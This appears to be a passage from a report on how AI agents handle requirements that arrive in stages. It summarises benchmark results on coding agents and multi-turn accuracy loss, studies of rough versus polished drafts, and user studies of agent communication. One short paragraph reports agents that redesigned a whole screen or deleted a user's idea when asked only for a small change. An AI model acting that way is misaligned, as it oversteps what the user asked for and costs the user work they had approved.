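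Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, tested newer models on 61 software tasks. The agents received all the requirements at once, received them in stages, or received them in stages along with up to two reports of faults at each stage. These are the percentages of tasks they completed:

| Model | All at once | In stages | In stages, with fault reports |
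|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0 | 68.9 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5 | 62.3 | 70.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9 | 37.7 | 63.9 |
| Average of 12 models | 40.3 | 51.6 | 64.1 |

The agents did better when they worked in stages, even though the final requirements were the same, perhaps because they had a separate turn for each part. Slinko and colleagues found that splitting a request made no consistent difference, but their messages didn't depend on what the agent had built, whereas Feng and colleagues' evaluator left out anything the agent had already done.

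When a stage failed its tests, agents given fault reports got everything in it working within two corrections only 15.4% of the time. Of the features that had worked at one stage, 11.4% failed at a later check. The user therefore has to recheck parts they have already approved, which makes each new draft more work to review.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *EvoCode-Bench* that errors also build up over longer projects. Their 26 tasks have 5 to 15 rounds each, and a run ends as soon as the agent's work fails a test. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.7% on single rounds when it started from a correct version of the earlier work, but 54.0% when it had to build on its own work, even counting the best of four attempts at each round. Some decline is inevitable when a run ends at the first failure, since an agent with a 77% chance of passing each round would pass three in a row only about 45%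 of the time.

Better models can reduce the number of rounds of feedback needed. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to build web pages that are easy to use. Its first versions of small games scored 75.3, about the same as the untrained model's after two rounds of automated feedback (75.2). But that feedback covered faults almost any player would dislike, not personal taste.

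### When a longer conversation makes the result worse

Working in stages can also make results worse. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task into small facts. In one complete problem, the user asks how long Jay will take to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts one message at a time.

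The 15 models did 39% worse on average when they received the facts this way. They tended to guess the missing details, give a full answer too early and then rely on that answer even after new facts contradicted it. Their best attempts got only slightly worse, but their results became much less consistent. The users were simulated, and Laban and colleagues think the models would do even worse with real users, who may wander off the subject or never supply all the facts.

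Newer models still have this problem, though much less so in programming. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of the same tasks and tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They also had the simulated user suggest changes along the way:

| How the user gave the task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 91.7% |
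| Over several messages | 55.4% |
| The same, with extra clarification that changed nothing | 51.0% |
| The same, with a change the user proposed and accepted | 49.9% |
| The same, with a change the user proposed and rejected | 47.4% |

On programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93% when the facts came over several messages, and Sonnet 5 from 97% to 88%. On database queries, both fell from 94% to about 42%. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) also found that accuracy dropped by up to about 30% when users changed their minds during a conversation.

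These results are compatible with the gains Feng and colleagues found. Their tasks were all software, where newer models handle separate messages well. Their agents could also reread files, run programs and respond to faults in what they had built. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the user added facts but never said what was wrong with an answer.

The rejected changes are a particular risk for an agent that shows several options. Chen and colleagues found that models often treated a rejected idea as if it still applied. The clinic's group discussed a deposit before choosing a different rule, so an agent that had followed the whole discussion might still build in the deposit.

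The agent could keep a short list of current requirements and work from that instead of the full conversation. The list should leave out rejected ideas altogether, because even in a single message, mentioning a change and then rejecting it lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 84.2%. Training can also help, and *Found in Conversation* (2026) used it to raise a small Llama model's accuracy on instructions split across messages from 44.7% to 71.7%.

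### Rough drafts, polished drafts and precise changes

Designers often show clients rough sketches because they expect clients to criticise sketches more freely than finished work. Kim, Xia and colleagues found some support for this in *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), when they showed ten people finished-looking screens made by Claude. One participant said shadows and rounded edges made a screen look like a final product, so he didn't think of changing it, whereas plain boxes would have invited changes. Another could no longer imagine an alternative after seeing the finished version.

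But nobody in this part of the study saw a rough version, so the participants were guessing how they would have reacted to one. And when the researchers asked what they would change, the ten participants made 332 requests. In 2002, Miriam Walker, Leila Takayama and James Landay compared rough and polished website prototypes and found that they revealed usability problems about equally well. Polish may stop people from volunteering criticism, but it doesn't seem to matter much once someone asks them to look for faults.

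A rough draft also can't show whether a page feels calm, so the agent would still have to make a finished one. Peng, Mackay and Koch (2026), in *Design Generative AI for Practitioners*, warn that designers using image generators often have to accept a plausible version and adjust it by hand. They built a tool that keeps earlier versions so a designer can go back and try another direction.

Users may also hold back requests because they don't trust the agent to make only a small change. In the study of finished-looking screens, one person planned to ask only for big changes because he was afraid the system would redesign everything. Another asked for an addition and got a rebuilt screen. A DiscoverLLM user complained that the model deleted an idea they had asked it to adjust. If the owner expects this, they may accept a cold confirmation message rather than risk losing the calm page. An agent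 can reduce the risk by changing only the part the owner selects and showing the old and new versions side by side.

Users don't always welcome more contact from an agent. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use the agents Operator and Manus to plan holidays, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000. The participants were generally impressed, but the agents overwhelmed them with communication and didn't adapt to different ways of working together.

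Elicitive user interfaces try to keep questions small by building them into the draft. The system might start with a rough sketch, then put a question mark beside a doubtful choice or add a button that shows alternatives. On the clinic's booking page, a question mark beside "first available therapist" could open the version with a menu and show how much longer patients would wait.

Twelve people tried a system of this kind and found it useful for their tasks. Their reactions to its questions varied more between people than between tasks. Three others used it for three days and developed clearer preferences about how it should ask. These studies are small, but they suggest that an agent could learn when a particular user wants a question and when they would rather see a draft.
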